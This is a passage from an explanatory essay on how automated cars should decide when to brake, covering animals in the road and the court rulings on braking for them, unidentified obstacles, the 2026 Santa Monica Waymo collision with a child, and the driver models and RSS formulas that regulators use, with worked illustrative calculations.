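Margines mentions avoidance manoeuvres, but human drivers get different advice. Polizei Sachsen's *Crashes with animals*, a page from the police of the German state of Saxony, tells drivers who cannot avoid an animal to brake firmly and drive straight on, because swerving could take them into a tree or an oncoming car. It gives this advice even though it likens a wild boar hit at 60 km/h to a 3.5-tonne rhinoceros. The two policies don't necessarily conflict, because an automated car that constantly monitors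 the neighbouring lanes might be able to swerve safely where a startled person could not.

*Opportunity to reduce speed with assistance during collision risks*, a page of a Volvo owner's manual, states that automatic braking can reduce the car's speed by up to 60 km/h for a vehicle ahead, 50 km/h for a cyclist and 45 km/h for a pedestrian, but by only 15 km/h for a large animal. The manual has no entry for small animals. It describes the large-animal function as mainly a way to soften collisions at higher speeds and most effective above 70 km/h.

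Slowing by 15 km/h still helps, because a car that hits a moose at 85 km/h instead of 100 has 28% less kinetic energy. But at 8 m/s² of braking, losing that much speed takes only half a second, so the system must either start braking very late or brake well below the car's limit. It would be a serious mistake to rely on it to stop for a deer.

In October 2025, a Waymo car killed a cat called KitKat in San Francisco. A death like this can have two explanations. If a cat is in plain view in the lane ahead, a car that hits it has either failed to recognise it or given too little weight to avoiding it. But if a cat slips under a stationary car, it may be hidden from every sensor when the car pulls away. Giving more weight to cats would not help then, because the car would need a sensor that covers the space underneath, or software that keeps track of a cat that has gone under and not come out.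 People angry about such a death need to know which explanation is right before they can say what the company should change.

### Whether the animal's own harm should count

Peter Singer, emeritus professor of bioethics at Princeton, told Berk that the goal should be "to minimize the harm that is caused" to all animals, human and nonhuman. In the threshold rule, B would then include the animal's suffering and death, with no discount for its species. A person's death can still count for more than a squirrel's, because the person may have much more to lose. A fox and a stray cat would count equally if they would suffer equally.

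Singer worries that programmers will be "speciesist", meaning biased towards humans and their companion animals. He would accept that compromise if the alternative were no concern for animals at all. He also thinks that experts and regulators should guide such decisions, rather than society leaving them to the market.

The German transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) to draw up guidelines for the technology. Under Rule 7 of its report, when harm is unavoidable, vehicles must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission agreed that animals are sentient and that humans have a duty to protect them. If injury to people can be ruled out, it said, protecting "highly developed animals" should always take priority over avoiding simple property damage. The report doesn't define "highly developed".

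Under both views, the car should brake for a dog if nobody is behind and gentle braking is enough, even if this causes the car some wear or damage. The views differ when sparing the animal puts a person at risk.

The commission's rules put the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations, meaning arguments about the greatest total benefit. If the only aim were to minimise total harm, it would be right to injure a passenger to save enough dogs, and the commission would not allow that. It admitted that even putting people before property can go wrong, for instance when a damaged road tanker spills oil, but it kept this fixed ranking because engineers could feasibly build it and it seemed likely to prevent the most accidents in most cases.

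Someone who shares Singer's view can answer that the ranking gives absurd results when the human harm is slight, since taken literally it puts a passenger's sore neck above a dog's life. The commission defends the ranking by saying that animals cannot have the same status as humans, but it doesn't argue for that claim. Even if humans do have a higher status, it doesn't follow that the smallest human injury outweighs the greatest harm to an animal.

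Probability is an even bigger problem for the ranking. The commission protects animals only where injury to people "can be ruled out", but hard braking always carries some risk. Suppose that braking for a dog on an empty road has a one in 100,000 chance of injuring a passenger. On a literal reading, the car must hit the dog. A more sensible reading would allow very small risks, but then someone has to set the limit and decide whether it is the same for a dog as for a squirrel. That means weighing harm to animals against risk to people, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

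The harm-minimising view is also incomplete, because it requires the designer to count the harm to a fox without specifying how large that harm is. The commission's ranking at least gives a clear answer when braking would certainly injure someone.

### Where the law draws the line

German road traffic regulations forbid a driver to brake hard without a compelling reason when someone is following. In *Verkehrsunfall nach Vollbremsung zum Schutz eines Fuchses* (2022), AG Pfaffenhofen, a local court in Bavaria, applied this rule to a woman who had braked for a fox. She had seen it beside the road, slowed down and then braked to a standstill. The car behind ran into hers, and the driver of that car injured her own hand. The other side paid two thirds of the braking driver's damage of about €9,100. She sued for the rest and lost.

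The court reasoned that the ban exists to protect following traffic from injury and damage, so only an interest of at least equal value can be a compelling reason to brake hard. It classed the fox as a small animal and ranked a car above it. A driver may show consideration for a small animal that poses no danger to the car, but only if this doesn't make traffic less safe. The ethics commission, however, ranks highly developed animals above property. The ruling is consistent with that ranking only if a fox is not highly developed, or if the court based its decision on the danger to the people behind.

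The judgment is weaker evidence than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the woman testified that the fox never entered the road, but a witness said that it ran across and back. The court relied on her account in finding that she had braked merely as a precaution. Second, she could not prove that the other driver had followed too closely, partly because she refused to pay the advance for an expert's reconstruction. With better proof of tailgating, the court might have divided the blame differently. For comparison, the Deutscher Anwaltverein's *Plötzliche Vollbremsung ohne Grund führt zu hoher Haftung* (2024) describes a case involving no animal, in which a driver overtook a lorry and then braked hard with no compelling reason. The court held him 70% liable.

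Austrian courts distinguish animals by size. The Supreme Court (OGH, 1978) held in a case about a cat that a driver must sometimes run over a small animal to avoid risking a rear-end collision. Later decisions applied this principle to a squirrel but not to a dog, which the court did not class as small. They also made an exception for several pheasants crossing together, because the birds could seriously damage the car. Since each pheasant is small, this exception suggests that the rule depends more on the danger to traffic than on the animal's own worth.

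Even where a driver should not have braked, the driver behind may bear more of the blame. In an Austrian case about a driver who braked for a cat, published by the legal database JUSLINE, an expert found that driving over the cat would not have affected the car's handling if the driver had held the wheel firmly. The judgment nevertheless records the view that the gross inattention of the driver behind contributed far more to the accident than the braking did.

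The Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland, in *BGE 115 IV 248* (1989), went much further in the animal's favour. A woman driving at 60 km/h braked sharply for two animals crossing the road, and the car behind ran into hers. She thought they were foxes, but the other driver said he had seen only a mouse. A cantonal court upheld her fine of 60 francs, reasoning that she should not have braked fully for either foxes or a mouse. The Federal Supreme Court overturned the decision. It held that when animals, and vertebrates in particular, suddenly appear on the road, even sharp braking is not unnecessary.

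The court gave several reasons. The driver behind must always keep a sufficient distance, so the driver in front need not normally allow for that person's inattention. Someone facing a sudden obstacle has to watch the road ahead and cannot be expected to check the mirror first. Braking is also the average driver's natural reaction, and the shock of hitting a living creature could make a driver lose control. Finally, the court considered that requiring drivers to carry on towards a vertebrate would be incompatible with respect for animal life.

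Only some of these reasons apply to an automated car. Its software feels no shock when it hits a fox, and it can monitor the van behind and the road ahead at the same time. Respect for animal life and the following driver's duty still apply. Someone who thinks the woman was right to brake mainly because she had no time to look behind could consistently think that a robotaxi in her place should not have braked.

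The two courts also applied different standards. The German court compared both parties with an "ideal driver", who would have known not to brake fully for a fox, while the Swiss court asked what it could fairly demand of an average driver. The driver test of correctness can therefore produce opposite results for the same animal, depending on whether the designer chooses the ideal driver or the average one.

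In June 2010, Emma Czornobaj stopped in the left lane of a highway near Montreal, Quebec, to rescue some ducklings. According to CTV News' *Appeal denied for driver convicted of deadly driving after stopping for ducks*, she parked and walked onto the median. A motorcyclist coming round a bend hit her car, and he and his teenage daughter died. infonews.ca's *Quebec woman who stopped on highway for ducks, causing fatal crash* reports that a jury convicted her of two counts each of criminal negligence causing death and dangerous driving causing death. She received 90 days in jail, served at weekends, and a ten-year driving ban.

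VICE's *The Quebec Woman Who Caused Two Deaths in a Failed Duck Rescue* reports that over 18,000 people signed a petition asking for her to receive the lightest possible sentence. The Quebec Court of Appeal upheld her conviction and sentence in June 2017, and one of its judges called the jail term "exceptionally lenient". In another case, before the Court of Québec (2018), the defence relied on the appeal decision when it asked for a similar 90-day term.

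In the Czornobaj case, the driver was convicted for leaving her car standing in a fast lane, not for making an emergency stop, though people sometimes cite the case as a warning against braking for animals. An automated car that stops for ducks must therefore also decide how long it can stay there, because the danger from behind may grow while it waits.

British law is different again, because its best-known list of animals applies only after a collision. Plant explains that the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to stop, give their details to anyone affected and report the accident to the police within 24 hours if they hit a horse, cow, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. The list leaves out cats, foxes and deer. Deer are among the most dangerous animals to hit, so danger to the car can't explain the selection. Ownership explains it better, because every animal on the list is livestock,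 a working animal or a pet, and probably has an owner who will look for it.

The list therefore doesn't tell a driver which animals to brake for. Rule 214 of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, comes closer. Plant quotes its advice to drive slowly past animals, give them plenty of room and be ready to stop. The advice doesn't distinguish between species. An automated car in Britain would need both rules, because it would have to slow down for cats as well as dogs and, if it hit one, identify which it was.

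### Four animals and three tests

This example applies the three tests of correctness to four animals. In each case, a car with perfect perception is travelling at 80 km/h and will hit an animal standing in its lane unless the car brakes hard. As in the earlier examples, hard braking causes 10 units of harm if nobody is behind the car and 200 if a van is close behind.

Braking prevents harm to people, including injuries, damage to the car and the owner's loss, as well as harm to the animal itself. Suppose the harm to people is 0 units for a squirrel, 25 for a cat, 60 for a dog and 300 for a deer. The harm to the animal is A, which has no set value in this example. Since the collision is certain, the harm test favours braking when the sum of the two exceeds the harm that braking causes. For the dog with a van behind, where braking causes 200 units of harm, that means 60 + A > 200, or A > 140.

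| Animal | Behind the car | Collision test | Driver test | Harm test | Do the tests agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | Nobody | Brake | Drivers differ | Brake if A > 10 | **No** |
| Squirrel | Van | Brake | Don't brake hard | Brake if A > 200 | **No** |
| Cat | Nobody | Brake | Brake | Brake | Yes |
| Cat | Van | Brake | Drivers differ | Brake if A > 175 | **No** |
| Dog | Nobody | Brake | Brake | Brake | Yes |
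| Dog | Van | Brake | Probably brake | Brake if A > 140 | **Only if A > 140** |
| Deer | Nobody | Brake | Brake | Brake | Yes |
| Deer | Van | Brake | Brake | Brake | Yes |

The numbers are made up, and the driver column is a judgement about what competent drivers would do. The court decisions support parts of that column. The Austrian rulings favour braking for a dog but not for a squirrel, while the Swiss ruling would excuse braking in all eight rows if the animal had appeared suddenly.

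The collision test gives the same result in every case, so a car built to pass it would brake as hard for a squirrel as for a deer. The other two tests mostly agree with it when the road behind is empty. Most of the disagreement arises when the van is behind the car, because braking is then risky enough that the right choice depends on the value of the animal itself.

The harm column shows how bad someone must consider hitting the animal for hard braking to be right. In the earlier examples, braking for a real pedestrian averted 1000 units of harm. A designer who thinks a dog's death is a fifth as bad as that would brake hard in front of the van, but one who thinks it is a tenth as bad would not. The ethics commission's ranking would rule out both calculations, because it would forbid hard braking for the dog, whatever the value of A, as long as braking put people in more danger than hitting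 the dog did.

The verdict for a deer with a van behind is less certain than the table suggests. The figure of 300 assumes a dangerous collision at speed, and the American average of one death per 10,000 collisions might justify a much lower figure. If harm to people were below 200, the verdict would depend on A here too, though for a moose it almost certainly would not.

The figures in the table also depend on the animal staying where it is. If there is a 50% chance that the dog will get out of the way in time, braking averts only half as much harm on average. With the van behind, A would then have to exceed 340 instead of 140.

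Gentler braking sometimes avoids the choice, but the car needs enough road. With a half-second delay, a car doing 80 km/h needs about 135 metres to stop at a gentle 2 m/s², which also gives the van plenty of time to slow down. The fox was only 60 metres away. Braking gently from there, the car would still reach the fox at 62 km/h, and the fox would gain less than 0.3 seconds to escape. Better sensors might have spotted it at 135 metres on an open road, but not if it came out from behind a hedge. If the car had been doing 50 km/h, it could have stopped gently in about 55 metres, just short of the fox.

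## Sudden obstacles and the standard of the careful driver

A fox that runs out from behind a hedge leaves the car too little road to stop, even if the car recognises it at once. In other cases, the car detects a dark shape with plenty of road to spare but can't identify it as a shadow, a plastic bag or a tyre. People call both sudden obstacles, but they raise different questions. For the dark shape, the question is how hard the car should brake for something that is probably harmless. For the fox, or a child who runs out between stopped cars, it is how fast the car should have been going.

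### Objects the car cannot identify

Different sensors fail on different objects. A shadow can look solid in a camera image, though lidar may show that the road there is flat. A plastic bag is harder to classify as harmless, because lidar detects a real object even though hitting it would not damage the car. A tyre is dangerous to hit at speed, but rubber reflects radar poorly. Some radar software also discounts stationary objects, because bridges, signs and drain covers produce so many echoes.

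The car doesn't need to name the object before it decides. It needs a list of what the object might be, a probability for each possibility, and the harm that braking would avert in each case. The rule from earlier, pB > C, then becomes

p₁B₁ + p₂B₂ + … > C

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 unidentified objects in its lanes. Of these, 950 are shadows or bags, for which braking averts nothing. Another 49 are tyres or similar debris, for which hard braking averts 100 units of harm each. One is a person lying in the road, for whom it averts 1000. As before, on an empty road hard braking causes 10 units of harm and light braking causes 1. The numbers are made up, but they allow a comparison of three policies:

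| Policy on an empty road | Harm from braking | Avoidable harm from hitting objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard for everything | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Ignore everything | 0 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| Brake lightly for everything, then hard for the 50 real hazards | 1,450 | 0 | 1,450 |

Braking hard for everything does more harm here than ignoring everything, even though ignoring everything means hitting the person. Braking lightly while the sensors collect more evidence is much better than either. If a van is always close behind, however, braking lightly does 5 units of harm each time, so slowing for all 1,000 objects would do 5,000 units, nearly as much as the 5,900 it could prevent, even before any hard braking. In that case the car should probably hold its speed and keep collecting evidence until a solid object becomes more likely.

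The best response also depends on the mix of objects. If 10 of the 1,000 were people and 40 were tyres, ignoring everything would result in a loss of 14,000 units, and on an empty road even braking hard for everything would be better. A designer can't choose one response to "unknown object" for every road, because the label covers both a bag on a motorway at noon and, as in Tempe, a woman crossing a street at night.

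Failing to brake for objects has caused collisions. NHTSA investigated Waymo over incidents that included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), the agency closed the case after 14 months without finding systemic safety violations. It had examined 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, and none led to a reported injury. A thin chain across a driveway gives a faint signal, so software that discards faint signals to prevent phantom braking might discard the chain too. That wouldn't explain the collisions with parked vehicles, which give a strong signal.

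The policy of braking lightly first works only if the car can identify the object before it has to brake hard. Suppose it can tell a bag from a tyre at 40 metres. With a half-second delay and braking of 8 m/s², it can stop within that distance from any speed up to about 78 km/h. Above that speed, it has to decide whether to brake hard before it can identify the object. The car could avoid this problem by driving more slowly or by using better sensors that identify objects from farther away.

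### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl on her way to school in Santa Monica. The fullest public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is preliminary and draws on video from the car and a school camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school. It then turned left and drove north at 17 mph, past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

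*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company voluntarily contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash.

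Santa Monica police said the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Where she crossed may affect legal blame, but it matters less for the car's design, since children outside schools often cross in the wrong place.

Accounts differ about the vehicle that hid her. Waymo and NHTSA described a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a line of cars at a stop sign. A driver should have been careful in either case, but especially near a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time, because a child might get out of one.

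NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day, and the presence of young pedestrians. It also plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they obey posted speed limits there, and what Waymo did after the impact.

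Neither investigation appears to have reached a conclusion. In March 2026 the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a later report on a separate inquiry, mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

### One mile per hour

Waymo's figures allow a simple calculation. A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d slows from speed v to speed u, where

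v² − u² = 2ad

In Santa Monica, braking therefore reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking over the same distance could have stopped the car from a speed of up to √253, or about 15.9 mph. So if the girl had been in the same place and the car had started braking at the same point, driving about 1 mph slower would have avoided contact.

This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. It uses the company's rounded figures and assumes constant braking. It also leaves out that a slower car would have covered less ground before the brakes took hold and given the girl more time to get clear. She came from the car's left and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width.

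The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. At 17 mph a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, so the Waymo had presumably left the slower zone less than two seconds before it hit her. At 15 mph, it would have stopped short of her in this calculation. Its speed was well below the limit where it hit her, but the danger from children getting out of cars continues past the end of the 15 mph zone.

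A designer has to choose a speed that works reasonably well for all the places where a child might appear, so it would be unfair to conclude that Waymo should have programmed the car to drive 1 mph slower. The 15.9 mph figure depends on where the girl happened to appear, which nobody could have known beforehand. Braking at 8 m/s², the car took about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. If she had stepped out one metre nearer, the car would have needed to be doing about 13 mph to avoid her.

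The calculation does show that Waymo's comparison leaves out the choice of speed. The company compared its car with a model of an attentive human driver "in this same situation", which presumably means one also driving at 17 mph. That tests how well the car responded once the girl was visible, but not the earlier decision to pass the queue at 17 mph, which NHTSA's question about caution also covers.

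In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs an initiative on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, offers a better defence of that decision. He said that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the child much harder. This is a good reason to prefer the Waymo to a driver who speeds past the school, but his point about impact speed also supports driving slower than the Waymo did.

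### How much precautionary slowing is enough

One strict standard for precautionary slowing would require a car always to be able to stop within the road it can see to be clear. On an open road, that is sensible and fairly easy to follow. Beside parked or queuing cars, a child could step out almost anywhere, so the clear distance may be only a few metres. With a half-second delay and braking of 8 m/s², these are the highest speeds from which a car can stop in time:

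| Distance at which the child appears | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 43 km/h (27 mph) |
| 10 m | 33 km/h (21 mph) |
| 5 m | 21 km/h (13 mph) |
| 2 m | 11 km/h (7 mph) |

To be sure of never hitting a child who runs out from behind a parked car, an automated vehicle would have to pass every row of parked cars at little more than walking pace. Few people would accept that speed on every city street, so a standard has to allow some risk of these collisions and specify how much.

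The threshold rule can help here if p is the probability that a hidden hazard appears as the car drives past. Suppose that slowing from 40 to 20 km/h along 200 metres of parked cars adds 18 seconds, which a designer counts as 0.001 units of harm. If a child runs out, the lower speed averts 500 units. Slowing is worthwhile when the chance of a child running out is above 0.001/500, or one in 500,000. The car should therefore keep its speed on a quiet street where the chance is one in five million, but slow down outside a school at 8:30, where it might be one in 20,000.

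Other people's time counts too. If ten cars are stuck behind, each with one person inside, the total delay is eleven times as long and the threshold rises to about one in 45,000. By these made-up numbers, the car should still slow down outside the school, because a few seconds are worth so little compared with a child's injury.

To apply such a rule, a car must detect that it is near a school at drop-off time and recognise signs such as a queue of parents' cars. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars map school zones, determine the speed limits there and detect children and groups of children. It also asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone, which would help show how rare such collisions are. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers.

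An operator can also keep its cars off the road at risky times. Blad reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin had asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours, because its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Pausing service removes the risk from Waymo's cars during those hours, but the total risk may rise if parents drive instead and are less careful.

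### The competent and careful driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have tried to define the careful driver in terms they can use in calculations. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first global regulation for approving an automated driving system. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive within a lane on motorways and similar roads and hand control back to a person when necessary. For situations without a more specific requirement, the regulation sets the standard at the level to which "a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks", according to the text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria.

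In *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain why regulators want a model of that driver. They cite an estimate, based on fatal accidents in Germany, that a car would need to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that it is about twice as safe as human-driven vehicles. Simulating the car and a modelled driver in the same dangerous situations is much quicker.

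UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, includes the guidance on these situations in an annex. The annex covers a vehicle that cuts in, a vehicle ahead that leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, and a vehicle ahead that brakes. One of its two driver models comes from Japan. When another vehicle cuts in, the modelled driver responds in these steps:

1. The driver perceives a risk when the other vehicle has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
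2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

Suppose the modelled driver is doing 100 km/h when a car doing 60 km/h starts to cut in. The gap closes at 11.1 m/s, so it shrinks by 12.8 metres in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts. It shrinks by another 6.2 metres while the braking builds up, and by a further 5.1 metres before the speeds match. The total is about 24 metres, so the driver avoids a collision if the gap was larger than that when the driver perceived the risk.

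Testers repeat this for many combinations of speed and distance. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication in the European Commission's research repository, describes how the results separate preventable from unpreventable situations. The automated system must avoid a collision in the preventable ones. In the example, it must avoid a collision when the gap is 25 metres, but it may crash when the gap is 20 metres.

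Yet an automated car might be able to avoid a collision with a gap of 20 metres. With the same brakes, it would need only 17 metres if it started braking half a second after the other car left the centre of its lane. A system that could have avoided the collision but didn't would still match the modelled driver. Matching the driver therefore shows that the system's braking was adequate, meaning no worse than a competent person's, but not that it was correct.

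The model's parameters also depend on which drivers the designers measured. Wang and colleagues report that the Japanese team determined them by having trained drivers perform emergency stops. They interpret "competent" as skilled in an emergency, which such experiments can measure, and "careful" as noticing risk in time. They warn that an overly careful driver would also be a poor reference, because a car held to that standard might be too conservative to be useful.

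The regulation's other model, the fuzzy safety model, rates danger by degree and brakes in proportion, so it can start braking gently before a collision is close. The two models differ in which collisions they classify as preventable, though both are meant to represent the same competent and careful driver. In simulations of 38 real near-crashes in which a vehicle had cut in, one of the two models generally braked later than the human drivers had.

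Neither model was designed for a case like the one in Santa Monica. Motorways have no school gates, and the danger in the regulation's three situations comes from other vehicles, which are usually visible before they become a threat. The regulation does control some behaviour before a hazard appears, by setting a minimum following distance, which at 60 km/h is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. School streets would need a similar rule for speed beside stopped cars.

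### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The modelled driver is never drunk, tired or distracted, so the standard is stricter than a comparison with average drivers. NIEON is presumably the peer-reviewed model behind the 14 mph figure.

NIEON's reaction time varies with the situation, whereas the UN regulation uses a fixed 0.75 seconds. The model estimates when the scene begins to contradict what the driver expected, and how quickly the evidence builds up after that. The driver responds later to a car ahead that brakes gradually than to a child who runs out from behind an SUV, because the evidence builds up more slowly. Waymo bases this timing on how people responded in recorded crashes and near-crashes. The model then applies a human-like evasive manoeuvre and calculates whether a collision occurs and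 at what speed.

This is more realistic than using one reaction time for every situation, but someone has to decide when the surprise begins. In Santa Monica, the modelled driver might become concerned when the girl's head appears beside the SUV, when she is clearly running, or when a car door opens in the queue. An earlier starting point gives the modelled driver more time to brake, so the Waymo looks less impressive by comparison.

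If the Waymo and the modelled human both brake at 8 m/s², with full force from the start, the human would have to start braking only about 0.26 seconds later than the Waymo to hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph. If the human started roughly another 0.15 seconds later, the car would hit her at 17 mph, before any braking. Waymo's claim may well be right, since a computer can start braking very quickly, but an outsider would need the model's assumed timing and braking to check it.

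A faster response is still valuable because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. A car doing 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. If Waymo's figures are correct, an attentive human driving at the same speed would probably have injured the girl much more seriously than its car did.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The driver-assistance company Mobileye took a different approach with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS has no model of what a person would perceive or how they would react. It uses physics and stated assumptions about other road users to calculate how much space a car needs. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, give the minimum distance behind another vehicle as

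d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. After responding, the rear car brakes at b₁ or harder. The hardest braking that one should reasonably expect from the front car is b₂.

The formula covers a bad but plausible sequence. The front car brakes as hard as expected. The rear car keeps speeding up until it responds, then brakes at the lowest rate the formula allows. The gap must be long enough for the rear car to stop without touching the front car.

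Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, while the front car may brake at 8 m/s². During its response time, the rear car travels 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 84.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 metres, so the minimum gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the minimum gap falls to about 30 metres.

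Changing other assumptions moves the answer just as much:

| Rear car brakes at | Response time | Front car may brake at | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 58 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 16 m |
| 6 m/s² | 1 s | 8 m/s² | 48 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 39 m/s² (4 g) | 61 m |

The last row uses Elli and Weast's example of a racing car that can brake at 4 g. They point out that designing for such a theoretical worst case will make an automated car overly conservative. The formula can give a gap only after someone decides what behaviour is reasonable to expect, so it doesn't settle how cautious a car should be.

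The choice between 58 and 30 metres also affects drivers behind. A car that keeps 30 metres will have to brake at 6 m/s² if the car in front makes an emergency stop, which is a problem for a van following closely. A car that keeps 58 metres can brake more gently, but other drivers will keep moving into the space. At 60 km/h, the same assumptions give gaps of 30 and 17 metres. The 26.7 metres in UN Regulation 157 lies between them, so a car on a motorway could meet one standard and still be too close under the other.

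RSS also specifies how the car must respond to a dangerous situation, which arises when both the sideways distance and the distance ahead are too small. If the distance ahead became too small last, the car must brake at b₁ or harder. If the sideways distance became too small last, because another car has cut in very close, braking may not be enough and the car may have to move sideways.

Unlike a model of emergency reactions, RSS can apply before a hazard is visible. One of its principles is to be careful where visibility is limited, by assuming that someone hidden might come out at up to some reasonable speed. That speed is hard to choose for a school street. A child walking at 1.2 m/s takes 0.8 seconds to cover the metre between a stopped SUV and the car's path, but one running at 3 m/s takes 0.3 seconds. A designer who assumes that children walk will let the car drive faster past the queue,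 but some children move quickly, as the girl in Santa Monica did.

### Who chooses the numbers

All of these standards contain numbers that people have to choose. Measurements can show how quickly trained drivers brake and how hard cars can stop, but not whether the reference should be an average driver or an excellent one, or how fast to assume a hidden child will run. Two companies could both follow RSS, choose different values and disagree about whether the same stop was correct.

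The alternative is often vague wording. The draft European rules of 2021 required an automated car to avoid "harsh braking" except in emergencies, to leave "sufficient space" and to be "cautious" at intersections. Elli and Weast object that the draft defined none of these terms, so developers could interpret them very differently. If one developer considers 3 m/s² harsh and another 6 m/s², both of their cars will comply but will respond very differently to the dark shape in the lane.

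Elli and Weast recommend RSS as the remedy. Both worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye, the company that developed RSS, so they had an interest in regulators adopting it. RSS also doesn't define harsh braking by itself. They say that once somebody has set the boundary between foreseeable and unexpected braking, the formulas can use it as an input. This replaces a vague word with a number that somebody still has to justify.

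Defenders of such standards can reply that a stated number is easier to inspect and correct. For example, the same draft rules required a time to collision of at least 4 seconds with a vehicle approaching from behind during a lane change. Elli and Weast show that this requires the same gap of 4 metres whether the two vehicles are travelling at 5 and 4 m/s or at 25 and 24 m/s, although 4 metres is far too little at the higher speeds. They propose a limit that increases with speed. With braking of 6 m/s² and no response delay, it would be 0.8 seconds at 18 km/h and 4 seconds at 86 km/h.

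Elli and Weast could find that error because the draft contained a number to test, whereas no calculation can show that an undefined term such as "harsh braking" is wrong. This seems a good reason to state the numbers, even when the first choices are poor. The argument is weaker if a company chooses them privately, because nobody outside the company can check them, or if regulators treat a number as settled once it is in a regulation.

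Before the Santa Monica collision, a standard might have set a maximum speed for passing a queue of stopped vehicles outside a school at drop-off time. Waymo could have designed the car to meet that limit, parents could have objected that it was too high, and NHTSA could now compare it with the car's 17 mph. Without such a standard, NHTSA has to decide after the collision what "appropriate caution" required.

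## Cautious drivers and learning when to brake from people

Three drivers approach the same spot at 50 km/h on different mornings. Each time, a man is standing near the kerb, looking at his phone. The cautious driver brakes gently to 30 km/h. The average driver lifts off the accelerator and coasts past. The late driver, who brakes only when he has to, stays at 50 km/h. The man never steps into the road, and all three drivers pass him safely.

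A company could use recordings like these to teach a car when to brake, instead of choosing the numbers in a standard itself. It would first have to decide which of the three responses to label as correct, and it couldn't use the outcomes to decide because they are all the same.

Suppose slowing down is worthwhile if such a pedestrian steps out one time in 100, but not if he steps out one time in 10,000. He would stay on the kerb 99% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second, so watching him stay there once is almost no evidence either way. The company would need about 300 similar recordings in which nobody stepped out to be fairly confident that the risk was below one in 100.

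Even a large set of recordings can mislead, because the car's response affects what the pedestrian does. If a cautious driver slows down, the pedestrian may take this as an invitation to cross. The recording then shows a person in front of a braking car, which makes the braking look necessary, though the pedestrian might have waited if the driver had kept going.

Under the harm test, the cautious driver could be right to brake every morning even if nobody ever steps out. But applying that test requires a braking threshold, which is what the company hoped to learn from the recordings.

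### Predicting what a driver will do

The least ambitious use of the recordings is to predict whether a driver will brake, without judging whether they should. A collision warning system could use this prediction to stay silent when the driver is about to brake anyway, which would reduce false alarms.

Wang, Xi and Zhao (2018), in *Learning and Inferring a Driver's Braking Action in Car-Following Scenarios*, built a predictor of this kind from the everyday trips of 49 drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They used only stretches in which the driver was following another vehicle, 72,166 in all, averaging 87 seconds each.

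The software receives the gap to the vehicle ahead, the driver's speed, the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, and a figure that the paper calls time to collision. But the paper divides the gap by the driver's speed rather than the closing speed, so the figure is the time the car takes to cover the gap.

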